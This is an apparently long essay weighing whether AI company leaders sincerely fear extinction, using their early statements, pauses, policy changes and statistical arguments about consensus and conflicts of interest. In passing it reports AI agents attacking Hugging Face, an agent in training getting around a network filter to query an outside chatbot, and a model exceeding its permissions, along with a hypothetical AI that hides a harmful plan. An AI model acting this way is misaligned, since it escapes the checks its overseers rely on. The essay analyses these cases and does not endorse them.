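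Yudkowsky described an AI that had made people happy in 10,000 tests but whose actual goal was to produce smiles. Once it was powerful enough, it would ignore people and cover everything with smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because it would need a detailed understanding of people yet have an absurdly crude goal. He also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might first make a mistake that stopped them, so unsafe designs would often not work. When Yudkowsky imagined an AI hiding a dangerous plan inside a cure for malaria, Amodei was surprised that its makers would not notice.

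Amodei accepted that an AI could in principle be very capable and pursue a worthless goal. He also proposed precautions, such as limiting how much an AI stored between requests so it had less scope to manipulate users. But he told Yudkowsky that the importance of the whole field was still under debate. The transcript that MIRI published shows that Amodei took the question seriously more than seven years before he co-founded Anthropic, but not that he was already giving the warnings he gives now.

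The resemblance is much closer by 2017, when Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI, which did not yet sell anything. Alexander quotes a podcast from that July in which Amodei worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate. The same year, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Amodei asks for something similar in his September 2026 essay, so he did not invent the idea for Anthropic's share sale.

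Between 2013 and 2017 Amodei may have become more worried because he learned more about AI. But in those years he also moved into a job that existed because people were worried, and the dates don't show how much each contributed to his worry.

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, which Tom's Hardware dates to 2010. His best-known early interview was part of Alexander Kruel's *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, which began in 2011. Kruel asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within about a year of human-level AI, and added that nobody had a good estimate. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

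Legg therefore gave his warning before DeepMind had a product but after he had a company to build. In Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, Legg lists the safety of advanced AI among his interests, but the interview is undated, so it can't establish whether that interest came before the company.

### What the dates rule out

These statements are strong evidence against the simplest cynical explanation, that AI companies made up the danger to sell chatbots. Altman and Legg were talking about extinction long before ChatGPT existed. There was also little money in the subject at the time. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main organisations studying it, at about $1 million each.

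But a person with no product may still have an interest. Altman was already a technology investor when he wrote his posts. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reported that by June 2015 he had put money into a company doing what he called AI safety research. He told the same conference audience that AI would probably end the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He may have been joking, but he evidently combined fear with commercial enthusiasm before OpenAI existed.

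Altman's fear soon helped him to start a company. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit but pay its staff like a start-up. He thought he could recruit many of the field's top 50 people. Musk had also long warned about AI, and Fortune (2023) credits him with helping to attract Sutskever and other important recruits.

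A month later, in an email published by Internal Tech Emails as *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman suggested waiting to release a letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way, because more people would then be willing to support it. He may have been right, but waiting also meant that the public would hear about the danger from someone who had just founded a laboratory to deal with it. The email shows that, before OpenAI was announced, Altman was thinking about how a warning and a company could help each other, though it doesn't show that he was insincere.

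#### Who becomes a founder

Early fear is also weaker evidence than it seems because people who feared AI reacted in different ways. Some wanted nobody to build it, and some thought they were the wrong people to try. Those who started laboratories were mostly the ones who thought both that AI was extremely dangerous and that they could handle it better than others.

Suppose that in 2015 there were 1,000 people able to start a leading AI laboratory, and that 100 of them feared it could end humanity:

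| | Afraid of AI | Not afraid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to start a laboratory | 100 | 900 |
| Share who do | 10% | 1% |
| Founders | 10 | 9 |

More than half of the founders would be afraid of AI, compared with a tenth of the people who could have founded a laboratory. All ten frightened founders would be sincere and would have held the belief before they had a company. But this would be true whether or not AI is dangerous. The numbers are made up, but in any field where fear motivates people to start companies, frightened people will be overrepresented among founders.

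The same process selects for self-confidence, because the 90 frightened people who stayed out include everyone who feared AI and did not trust themselves with it.

In his interview with Kruel, Legg gave an early version of the reasoning that might lead someone frightened of AI to build it. Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to create it. Legg saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because it is hard to make something safe without knowing what it is or how it will work. The argument is reasonable and may be correct. But people who accepted it had more reason to build AI than people who rejected it, so we would expect to hear it from those who went on to do so.

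### What the companies have given up

A costly signal is an act that an insincere speaker would find too expensive to imitate. Suppose a pause in training costs a company C and brings it a benefit B, such as a better reputation or less trouble with the government. Suppose also that its leaders would pay V to reduce the danger itself. For leaders who don't believe in the danger, V is zero. The pause separates believers from pretenders only if

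B < C < B + V.

If C is smaller than B, a pretender would pause too. If C is larger than B + V, even a believer would carry on.

OpenAI has paused several times since its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026 it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models, for products it meant to release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

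On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

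Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* in August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise their tasks) for several weeks.

These were real sacrifices in an industry where a few weeks can decide who has the best model. But the two-week pause may not have cost OpenAI enough to be strong evidence of what its executives believed. If it delayed a model that would earn $10 billion a year, it cost the company about $400 million. Legislators were already discussing a kill switch, and if the pause made a law that would cost OpenAI $20 billion 2 percentage points less likely, it paid for itself, so an executive who thought extinction was nonsense might have made the same decision.

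The September pause is better evidence because it was broader and had no fixed end. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive too, although an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI's leaders were clearly afraid of something, but the prospect of lawsuits and angry customers would be enough to explain their fear.

A company gives stronger evidence that it fears a catastrophe when it holds back before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April is a better example of this, because no public accident had forced the company to act. OpenAI also paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, in early August because it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. But OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face by then. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating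 on 1 September and two days later began releasing a version of Astra that refused advanced hacking requests.

### Conduct that points the other way

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

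A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would seriously hurt the company. A company that is far ahead loses little by stopping for a few months, but one that is level with its rivals could lose its position. Anthropic no longer pledges to pause when it lacks a significant lead. If every developer followed the same rule, none would have to pause in a close race, however dangerous the models had become, because none would have a significant lead. In fairness to Anthropic, it changed the policy openly instead of waiting to break it.

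On 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay asked the industry to slow down, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The model scored 58 on an index of general ability from the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 53 for the leading models earlier that month. The release broke no commitment, because Amodei had asked companies to slow down together and had not promised that Anthropic would do so alone. But it did advance the frontier he wanted to slow. Announcing a delay of a few weeks alongside the essay would have been good evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote.

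Safety spending is another possible test. Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. In one sample week, the company reportedly used 6 per cent of its research computing for safety.

The figure covers only one week, which may be unusual, and people can disagree about which experiments count as safety research. Some of that research needs clever people more than computers. The right share also depends on what more computing would achieve, as well as on how large the danger is. But doubling the share to 12 per cent would have cut the computing for other research by only about 6 per cent. If progress were proportional to computing, that would slow Anthropic by roughly three weeks a year. A company can't easily claim that this delay would lose it the race while also hoping that the whole industry will slow down by a year or two.

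OpenAI's early promises have not held up well either. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Eight years later the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within days. Fortune cites a Reuters report that several researchers had written to the board about a new AI they thought could threaten humanity. The board publicly blamed Altman's lack of candour, not a dangerous model, so his dismissal didn't directly test the promise. But since the board couldn't keep him out for a week, it would probably have struggled to stop him from releasing a profitable product.

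### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Many people think that all these details miss the obvious point. The headline of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states it well, and Newport's "doom trolling" complaint rests on the same idea. The argument about sincerity goes like this:

1. Someone who believed that his work might kill everyone would stop doing it.
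2. The developers have not stopped.
3. So they don't believe it.

The usual reply is that somebody else would build the technology anyway, probably less carefully. Hagy (2023) gives the purest version of this reply, writing that Musk and Altman agree that AI could wipe out humanity, and that this is why they are racing each other to build it.

The reply does undermine the first step. Suppose a developer cares only about preventing a catastrophe. He should then compare the risk if his company takes part with the risk if it stays out:

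| Effect of the company | Risk if it builds | Risk if it stays out | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It makes the field more careful | 18% | 20% | Build |
| It speeds up the race | 22% | 20% | Stop |

The danger is about equally terrible in both rows. His decision depends on a difference of two percentage points in either direction, which nobody knows how to measure. So a sincere person could keep building something he thought had an 18 per cent chance of killing everyone. Other sincere people would refuse on principle, much as a doctor might refuse to take part in an execution that will go ahead without him.

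But an insincere developer who wants to get rich has reason to give the same reply, since "others would build it anyway" excuses everything he already planned to do. If 90 per cent of sincere developers and 90 per cent of insincere ones would say it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing it should not change anyone's opinion of whether the speaker is sincere. Neither the "they would stop" argument nor the reply to it proves whether the developers are honest.

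In an email of May 2015, Altman used the reply as a reason to create OpenAI, so he at least did not think it up to excuse the company's later behaviour.

#### Whether others would have built it

The reply could also be false. Karen Hao argues in her book *Empire of AI* that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable". Wink writes in his review that the race argument raised billions of dollars and set off a global arms race. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody outside Silicon Valley would have got more than $1 billion without a clear purpose. On this view, OpenAI helped to create the competition that everyone now gives as a reason to continue.

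Hao's argument is more convincing about timing than about the outcome. Google had already bought DeepMind in 2014 and had the money and researchers to continue without OpenAI, though perhaps more slowly. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two through pacing, so he evidently thinks such a delay is very valuable. If OpenAI's founders sped up the whole field by a year or two, they did harm on a similar scale.

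Amodei could answer, as he does about the pause proposed in 2023, that a year's pause is more useful once there are strong models to study. This is plausible, but it gives a developer a reason to race in the early years and ask for a slowdown only once it has reached the front.

We can learn more from what developers do about the race than from the fact that they mention it. A developer that sincerely keeps going only because of its competitors should want a rule that stops every developer, including itself. It should also say in advance what would make it stop alone, and use any lead it has for safety. Amodei has asked for a common rule, and Anthropic used some of its lead for safety when it held back Mythos Preview. But Anthropic weakened its policy in February, which made it harder to say when it would stop.

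### Sincere beliefs that pay

The discussion so far has treated developers as either sincere or insincere. But a developer can also sincerely believe what suits him, because he accepts welcome arguments quickly and looks for faults in unwelcome ones. Tests of sincerity can't detect this bias.

The founders' opinions of one another seem to follow this pattern. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that Hassabis could create a dictatorship with AI, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought its leaders did not take the danger seriously enough. Musk later started xAI. They each concluded that the world would be safer if they ran a new AI company.

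The founders can't all be running the safest laboratory, so at least some of them must be wrong, and their mistakes all favour themselves. If the mistakes were random, we would expect some founders to decide that a competitor was more careful and close their own company. Selection could explain part of this without any self-deception, since people who trusted Google to build AI safely had less reason to found a rival. But once a founder's company is worth a trillion dollars, he has an enormous incentive not to change his mind.

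Amodei has become less confident that AI developers will cooperate on safety, a change that suits his company. In 2013 he and Karnofsky thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it hard, according to MIRI's summary. By 2017 Amodei only hoped that developers would cooperate. His company's policy now lets it keep building if rivals won't. He may have learned from experience. Hedley recalled that when he presented the plan for a coalition, Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Several years of such meetings would make most people less optimistic. We can't tell from outside how much of the change came from the meetings and how much from having his own company.

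Altman's beliefs are harder to establish. *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* reports that Hao interviewed more than 90 people and none could say for certain what he believes, because he seems to agree with opposing views depending on whom he is talking to. His 2015 posts remain the best evidence that he once feared human extinction, but they are more than eleven years old.

Self-interest gives readers more reason to doubt an AI developer's reasons for continuing than to doubt his warning. To justify running an AI company, someone who thinks AI could kill everyone also needs to believe that others would build it without him and that his company makes the outcome better. If he gave up either of these beliefs, he would have to consider closing the company, whereas he could give up the fear and carry on with a clear conscience.

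The warning is still somewhat suspect. A harmless technology wouldn't need an especially careful company to build it, so a founder who sees himself as the responsible one has some reason to want the danger to be real. But one can believe that Amodei is sincerely afraid of AI and still doubt that Anthropic makes it any safer.

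## How much agreement proves when interests are shared or differ

Even a sincere executive can misjudge the danger, so a reader may check whether others agree. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic compete with one another, yet they all signed the extinction statement, along with professors who had no AI models to sell. But agreement among a hundred people may be no better evidence than one person's opinion if they all agree for the same reason and that reason has nothing to do with the facts.

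A common cause is a single factor, such as a shared interest or a shared source, that makes several people say the same thing whether or not it is true. Philosophers of science have long thought about this problem, because scientists also have salaries and sponsors.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that someone who can't check a claim should rely on experts' agreement about it only if the experts' knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. The experts might instead be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a broken watch, or they might share a prejudice.

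They might also have decided to speak with one voice. Leading geneticists did this in a 1956 report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. They hid major disagreements about safe doses because they feared that physicists would claim to be the experts on radiation safety. They also thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

Miller gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

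- Social calibration: the people who agree mean the same thing by what they say and use the same standards of evidence.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: different kinds of evidence seem to support the view, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- Social diversity: the people who agree have different backgrounds and interests.

Each condition is a matter of degree. If a group fails them, its view may still be true, but the agreement adds little to any other reasons to believe it.

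Diplomats often avoid social calibration on purpose. The agreement on population policy from the 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo left terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, so that governments that disagreed could all accept it. The extinction statement has a similar weakness. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent this century could sign it, and so could someone who expects everybody to die within ten years. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics means still use the same equations, but people who worry about AI have no agreed method of calculating the risk. The signatures therefore show little more than agreement that the risk deserves priority.

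A pattern that shows up under several types of microscope is a good example of apparent consilience. The pattern is probably in the sample, because different microscopes are unlikely to distort it in the same way. Miller asks only that the evidence *seem* to agree, since scientists have several methods for combining evidence that can give different answers. The British tests of Claude Mythos Preview and the records of the attack on Hugging Face are two different kinds of evidence that AI agents can do serious damage. Neither bears directly on the risk of extinction, which people infer mostly from theoretical arguments.

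### Why incentives belong under social diversity

Miller uses an imaginary case to show why it matters who the researchers are, even when they reach the same answer by different methods. In the case, scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, and chemical studies suggest that cigarette smoke becomes less harmful in the open air. It then emerges that tobacco companies helped to pay for all the studies. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

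An interest can therefore influence which evidence exists, as well as what people say about it. Checking that the evidence is varied doesn't rule this out, so a reader also has to look at who agrees. In the smoking case, Miller would want agreement from public- and private-sector researchers with different financial ties, and from both smokers and non-smokers. This applies strongly to AI, because developers produce much of the evidence about their own models.

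Diversity of incentives is how much people who agree differ in what they would gain or lose by saying so. It is only one part of social diversity. Miller compares diversity to the design of a randomised drug trial, which has to control for known influences, such as age and sex, and for ones nobody has thought of. Five professors who own no shares in any AI company might still have the same blind spots because they trained in the same department.

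### What one more voice can add

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Jonah Schupbach explains how much another method adds when scientists have already got the same result in other ways. The same reasoning applies to a sixth witness when five already agree.

His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. Brown thought their unusual size and shape might be the cause, so he tried pollen from other plants, but it moved too. To test whether a vital force moved the pollen, he tried powdered minerals, and they also moved. Later experimenters changed the container, the liquid and the lighting. Early in the twentieth century, physicists concluded that molecules of the liquid were knocking the particles about.

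Many of these experiments were similar and could have gone wrong for the same reasons. Schupbach therefore rejects the common view that results must be statistically independent to count as diverse. Brown would have learned almost nothing from testing yet another kind of pollen, but testing a speck of stone let him rule out every explanation that depended on living matter. A new result helps if the favoured explanation predicts it and a rival that has not yet been ruled out predicts the opposite.

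Ruling out a rival explanation matters more when that explanation was plausible. Suppose a reader who has heard several developers' warnings thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the danger is real, a 60 per cent chance that there is no danger and the developers have a commercial motive, and a 10 per cent chance of something else. If new evidence eliminates the commercial explanation and fits the other two equally well, his estimate of the danger should rise to 30/40, or 75 per cent. If he had given the commercial explanation only 5 per cent and "something else" 65 per cent, his estimate should rise only to about 32 per cent. So people who find the commercial explanation most plausible should learn the most from a warning it can't explain.

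The danger and the commercial motive could also both be real. Schupbach allows for this, since molecules and a vital force could in principle both have moved Brown's particles. Two such explanations still compete, because once we accept one, the observation gives us no further reason to accept the other. If commercial motives fully explain why executives warn, their warnings are no longer evidence of the danger. Evidence against the commercial explanation would make the earlier warnings count as evidence again.

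Witnesses rarely settle a question as cleanly as a speck of stone does. Schupbach's calculations assume that the favoured explanation makes the new result almost certain and the rival makes it almost impossible, but a professor with no stake in AI could still warn by mistake. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) also discusses limits of Schupbach's account when the agreement is between theoretical models. That is a reason to be cautious about agreement on extinction, where so much depends on theory.

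### Five insiders and one outsider

A simple model quantifies the difference between shared and different interests. In it, there is a 50 per cent chance that the leaders of AI developers ("insiders") share an interest so strong that they all warn of catastrophe regardless of the facts. If they don't share it, each judges the evidence separately and warns with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. An outsider judges the evidence equally well but never has the interest.

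A single insider warns with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the danger is real, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio, which compares these two probabilities, is 1.33. For *n* insiders who all warn, it is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2ⁿ).

The results for a reader who starts out thinking the danger 10 per cent likely are:

| Who warns | Likelihood ratio | Estimate of the danger | Chance that insiders share the interest |
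| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody yet | – | 10% | 50% |
| 1 insider | 1.33 | 12.9% | 81% |
| 2 insiders out of 2 | 1.31 | 12.7% | 93% |
| 3 insiders out of 3 | 1.21 | 11.8% | 97% |
| 5 insiders out of 5 | 1.08 | 10.7% | 99% |
| 1 outsider | 3 | 25% | 50% |

A unanimous warning from five insiders is weaker evidence of danger than a warning from one insider, and much weaker than a warning from one outsider. Even if the danger were real, each insider who judged separately would have a 40 per cent chance of missing it, so all five would warn only about 8 per cent of the time. Insiders who share the interest always warn. When all five warn, the reader should therefore be almost sure that they share the interest, which makes their warnings almost no evidence that AI is dangerous.

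If the reader knew that the five developers did not share the interest, the same five warnings would have a likelihood ratio of 3⁵ = 243, and his estimate should rise from 10 to 96 per cent. He would therefore learn far more by finding out whether developers gain from warning than by finding a sixth who agrees. But he would have to be very sure that they did not share the interest. If he still thought there was a 10 per cent chance that they did, the ratio would be only 1.7, and with a 1 per cent chance it would be 8.4.

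All these numbers are made up, and they give insiders' warnings very little weight, even though interested people usually pay some attention to the facts. Suppose instead that insiders who share the interest warn with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.3 for five unanimous insiders and 2.9 for twenty. More insiders do add evidence in this version, but it takes about twenty to equal one outsider.

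### When everyone agrees

The idea that too much agreement can weaken a case is older than probability theory. Under ancient Jewish law, a Sanhedrin of 23 judges tried capital crimes and had to acquit a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) argues that the rule makes statistical sense.

One of their examples is the police line-up. In their model, a witness picks out the suspect 52 per cent of the time if he is guilty and 13 per cent if he is innocent. These figures come from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime. But in the model, 1 per cent of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out from the others or the police steer witnesses towards him. Each witness then picks him 90 per cent of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

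If the suspect starts with a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, the probability of guilt rises as each of the first three witnesses picks him. If every later witness picks him too, it falls from the fourth onward and never reaches 95 per cent. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 goes wrong, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues get a similar result for the Sanhedrin, where excluding unanimous verdicts would have made false convictions much rarer. They admit that real judges talk to one another, so the exact figures are probably wrong.

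The AI model behaves the same way, and a shared commercial interest is much easier to imagine than a badly run line-up. An insider who doesn't warn therefore makes the other insiders' warnings stronger evidence. If four out of five insiders warn in the original model, the fifth shows that they don't all share an interest that would make them warn whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.08 to about 40, and the estimated probability of danger rises from 10.7 to 82 per cent.

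That jump is too large to take literally, because it assumes that nobody can resist the interest. If the interest instead makes each insider warn with probability 0.95, the ratio is 1.1 for five warnings out of five, 2.2 for four and 5.1 for three. Miller gives another reason not to give a few dissenters too much weight. If each of 100 people has a 95 per cent chance of holding some view, they will almost never all hold it, but at least 90 of them will about 99 per cent of the time. A strong bias can therefore produce an overwhelming majority with a few exceptions.

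A company's silence is informative only if the company had the same interest in warning as those that spoke. Meta's leaders didn't sign the extinction statement. If Meta stood to gain as much from warnings as OpenAI did, their silence would be evidence that this interest doesn't explain the warnings. If warnings threatened Meta's business in particular, their silence would be little evidence of why others signed.

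### How strongly money affects conclusions

Medicine has the best measurements of how strong such interests are, because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and four colleagues pooled 75 papers on the subject for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

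Studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 independent studies reported that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often, though Cochrane rated this evidence as low quality.

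The sponsored studies were no worse on the standard checks for bias, and were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways sponsors can influence a study, such as framing the question, choosing the design and reporting selectively. A reader who inspected each study with the usual checklist would have missed the sponsor's influence, and could find it only by comparing sponsored researchers with others. This supports Miller's decision to make social diversity a separate condition.

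The effect seems larger for opinions, which are closer to warnings than drug trials are. Varenicline is a drug that helps people stop smoking. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors’ Positions on Harms of Varenicline* reports that 84 per cent of opinion pieces were positive about the drug if the author had a conflict of interest or the industry had funded the article, compared with 39 per cent of the others.

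*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) found the most extreme case, in 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely than others to conclude that passive smoking was harmless, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. This figure is almost certainly a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 10 per cent of independent reviews had found no harm, it would mean that about 91 per cent of industry-linked reviews did. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so most readers could not have made the comparison themselves.

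Research on drinks gives an example of suspicious unanimity. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of studies on milk, soft drinks and fruit juices. None of the 16 interventional studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did. If the industry-funded studies had been as likely as the others to report an unfavourable result, the chance of getting none in 16 would have been about 1 in 1,600.

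These differences can arise even if money corrupted no one. A company may test its drug mainly where it expects good results and hire doctors who already like it. But a reader who sees only that the doctors agree has the same problem as if they had been corrupted, because the sponsor's interests influenced who was chosen.

An interest does not always make testimony worthless, either. Suppose it raised the probability of a true warning from 0.6 to about 0.76 and that of a false warning from 0.2 to about 0.25. Both would rise by 27 per cent, so the likelihood ratio would still be 3. An interest weakens the evidence when it increases false warnings by a larger proportion than true ones. Reviewers with tobacco ties seem to have said much the same thing whatever the facts were, whereas sponsors of drug trials mostly did not.

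Everyone knows which conclusion a drug or tobacco company would prefer, but people dispute which one AI developers would prefer. The medical figures therefore show how strongly an interest can influence conclusions, but not in which direction it would influence warnings about AI. Researchers could study AI in the same way by collecting several hundred articles about catastrophic risk, having people classify the conclusions without knowing who wrote them, and comparing authors who take money from developers with authors who don't. If the funded authors warned no more often than equally knowledgeable outsiders, it would be much less plausible that a shared interest drives the warnings. If they warned more often, the cause might be commercial, or it might be that people who are frightened of AI are drawn to the industry.

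### Different interests can still have the same effect

Aviezer Tucker proposed in 2003 that agreement shows knowledge if the group is large, nobody has forced its members to agree, and they have no interest or bias in common that could explain it. Soviet biologists' agreement with Trofim Lysenko's theories would fail this test, since those who rejected the theories could be sent to the Gulag. But Miller, drawing on the philosopher Miriam Solomon, objects that *different* biases can lead people to the same mistake.

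For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Some scientists correctly suspected bacteria, but the mistake lasted for several unrelated reasons. An eminent scientist published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking, while a single course of antibiotics could cure an infection. To support the bacterial theory, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria in 1984 and cured himself with antibiotics. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

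Something similar could happen with AI. An executive might warn because it impresses investors, a professor because it attracts grants, a campaigner because it brings in donations and a journalist because it attracts readers. Their incentives would differ, but all four would gain from warning. An outsider's agreement therefore adds the most evidence if he would lose by agreeing, or at least would gain as much by disagreeing.

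Outsiders may also have learned the argument from the same few books. Goldman gives the example of followers who believe whatever their guru tells them, and whose agreement is no stronger evidence than the guru's word alone. If five outsiders read the same book and adopt its author's view without question, the six opinions together have a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as the author's alone.

Readers who think for themselves add more evidence. Suppose a book about the danger convinces 60 per cent of its readers if the danger is real and 40 per cent if it is not. Each convinced reader multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 1.5, so five multiply them by about 7.6. Including the author's factor of 3 brings the total to about 23. But each unconvinced reader divides the odds by 1.5, so if five readers were convinced and five were not, their effects cancel and only the author's factor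 of 3 remains. A list of signatures can't show how many readers were unconvinced, because such readers rarely sign an open letter saying so.

This kind of connection can be easy to miss when people's interests are very different. Yudkowsky and Amodei's agreement about the danger may be weaker evidence than it looks, even though Yudkowsky wants nobody to build the machines that Amodei is trying to build. They were discussing the danger together in 2013, and anything Amodei took from Yudkowsky counts only once as evidence. Amodei's objections at the time count in his favour, because they suggest that he was not simply following Yudkowsky.

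Miller adds that people who learn from one another are often better informed. Scientists divide the work and rely on each other's findings, and a committee that argues properly may reach a better answer than any member would alone. So a shared source is a reason to judge the source itself, rather than ignore the group, and to look for people who reached the same view some other way, such as an engineer who had never heard the argument and became worried by what a model did.

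A reader can put these questions to any group that agrees:

- What exactly have they agreed on, and could people with very different beliefs have signed it?
- How many people could have joined them, and what do the ones who stayed out think?
- What does each of them gain or lose by agreeing, and what would a member lose by dissenting?
- Would they probably be saying the same thing if it were false?
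- If their interests differ, do those interests still favour the same conclusion?
- Where did each of them get the idea, and how many of those sources are really separate?
- How many kinds of evidence do they rely on, who produced it, and is anyone ignoring evidence against it?
- Which other explanation of their agreement is still plausible, and whose opinion would help to rule it out?

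## Who warns and who does not, sorted by what they stand to gain

The heads of AI companies are a small minority of the people who warn about AI. Professors, former employees and campaigners also warn about it, while some people who make a lot of money from AI call the danger imaginary. If a shared commercial interest explained the warnings, people without that interest would warn much less often, and people who would lose by warning would hardly ever do it.

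The table sorts the best-known speakers by what a public warning would probably do for them:

| Effect on the speaker | People who warn | People who do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It may pay | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis; safety researchers at developers, such as Evan Hubinger; heads of nonprofits that study the danger, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky | Most employees of the same developers |
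| It probably costs something | Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon; staff of Meta and Nvidia who signed "Pacing the Frontier" | Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun |
| No evident commercial stake | Geoffrey Hinton (since leaving Google), Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell; about half of the AI researchers in a large survey | Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan; much of the other half |

Some of these placements are debatable. If warnings lose developers money on balance, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis belong a row lower, where their warnings would count for more. Yudkowsky sells no AI, but his institute depends on donations from people who think AI is dangerous. The survey respondents gave no public warning, but an anonymous questionnaire is a way to learn what researchers think when they won't be quoted by name.

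Most people in the middle row stay quiet or reassure, as you'd expect from their interests, so those who do warn are the most informative. People in the bottom row, who have no stake, disagree with one another.

### What 1,580 AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

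The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. AI Impacts also combined the answers to three versions of the question. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

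These estimates cover both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so someone who answered 10 per cent may think extinction much less likely than that.

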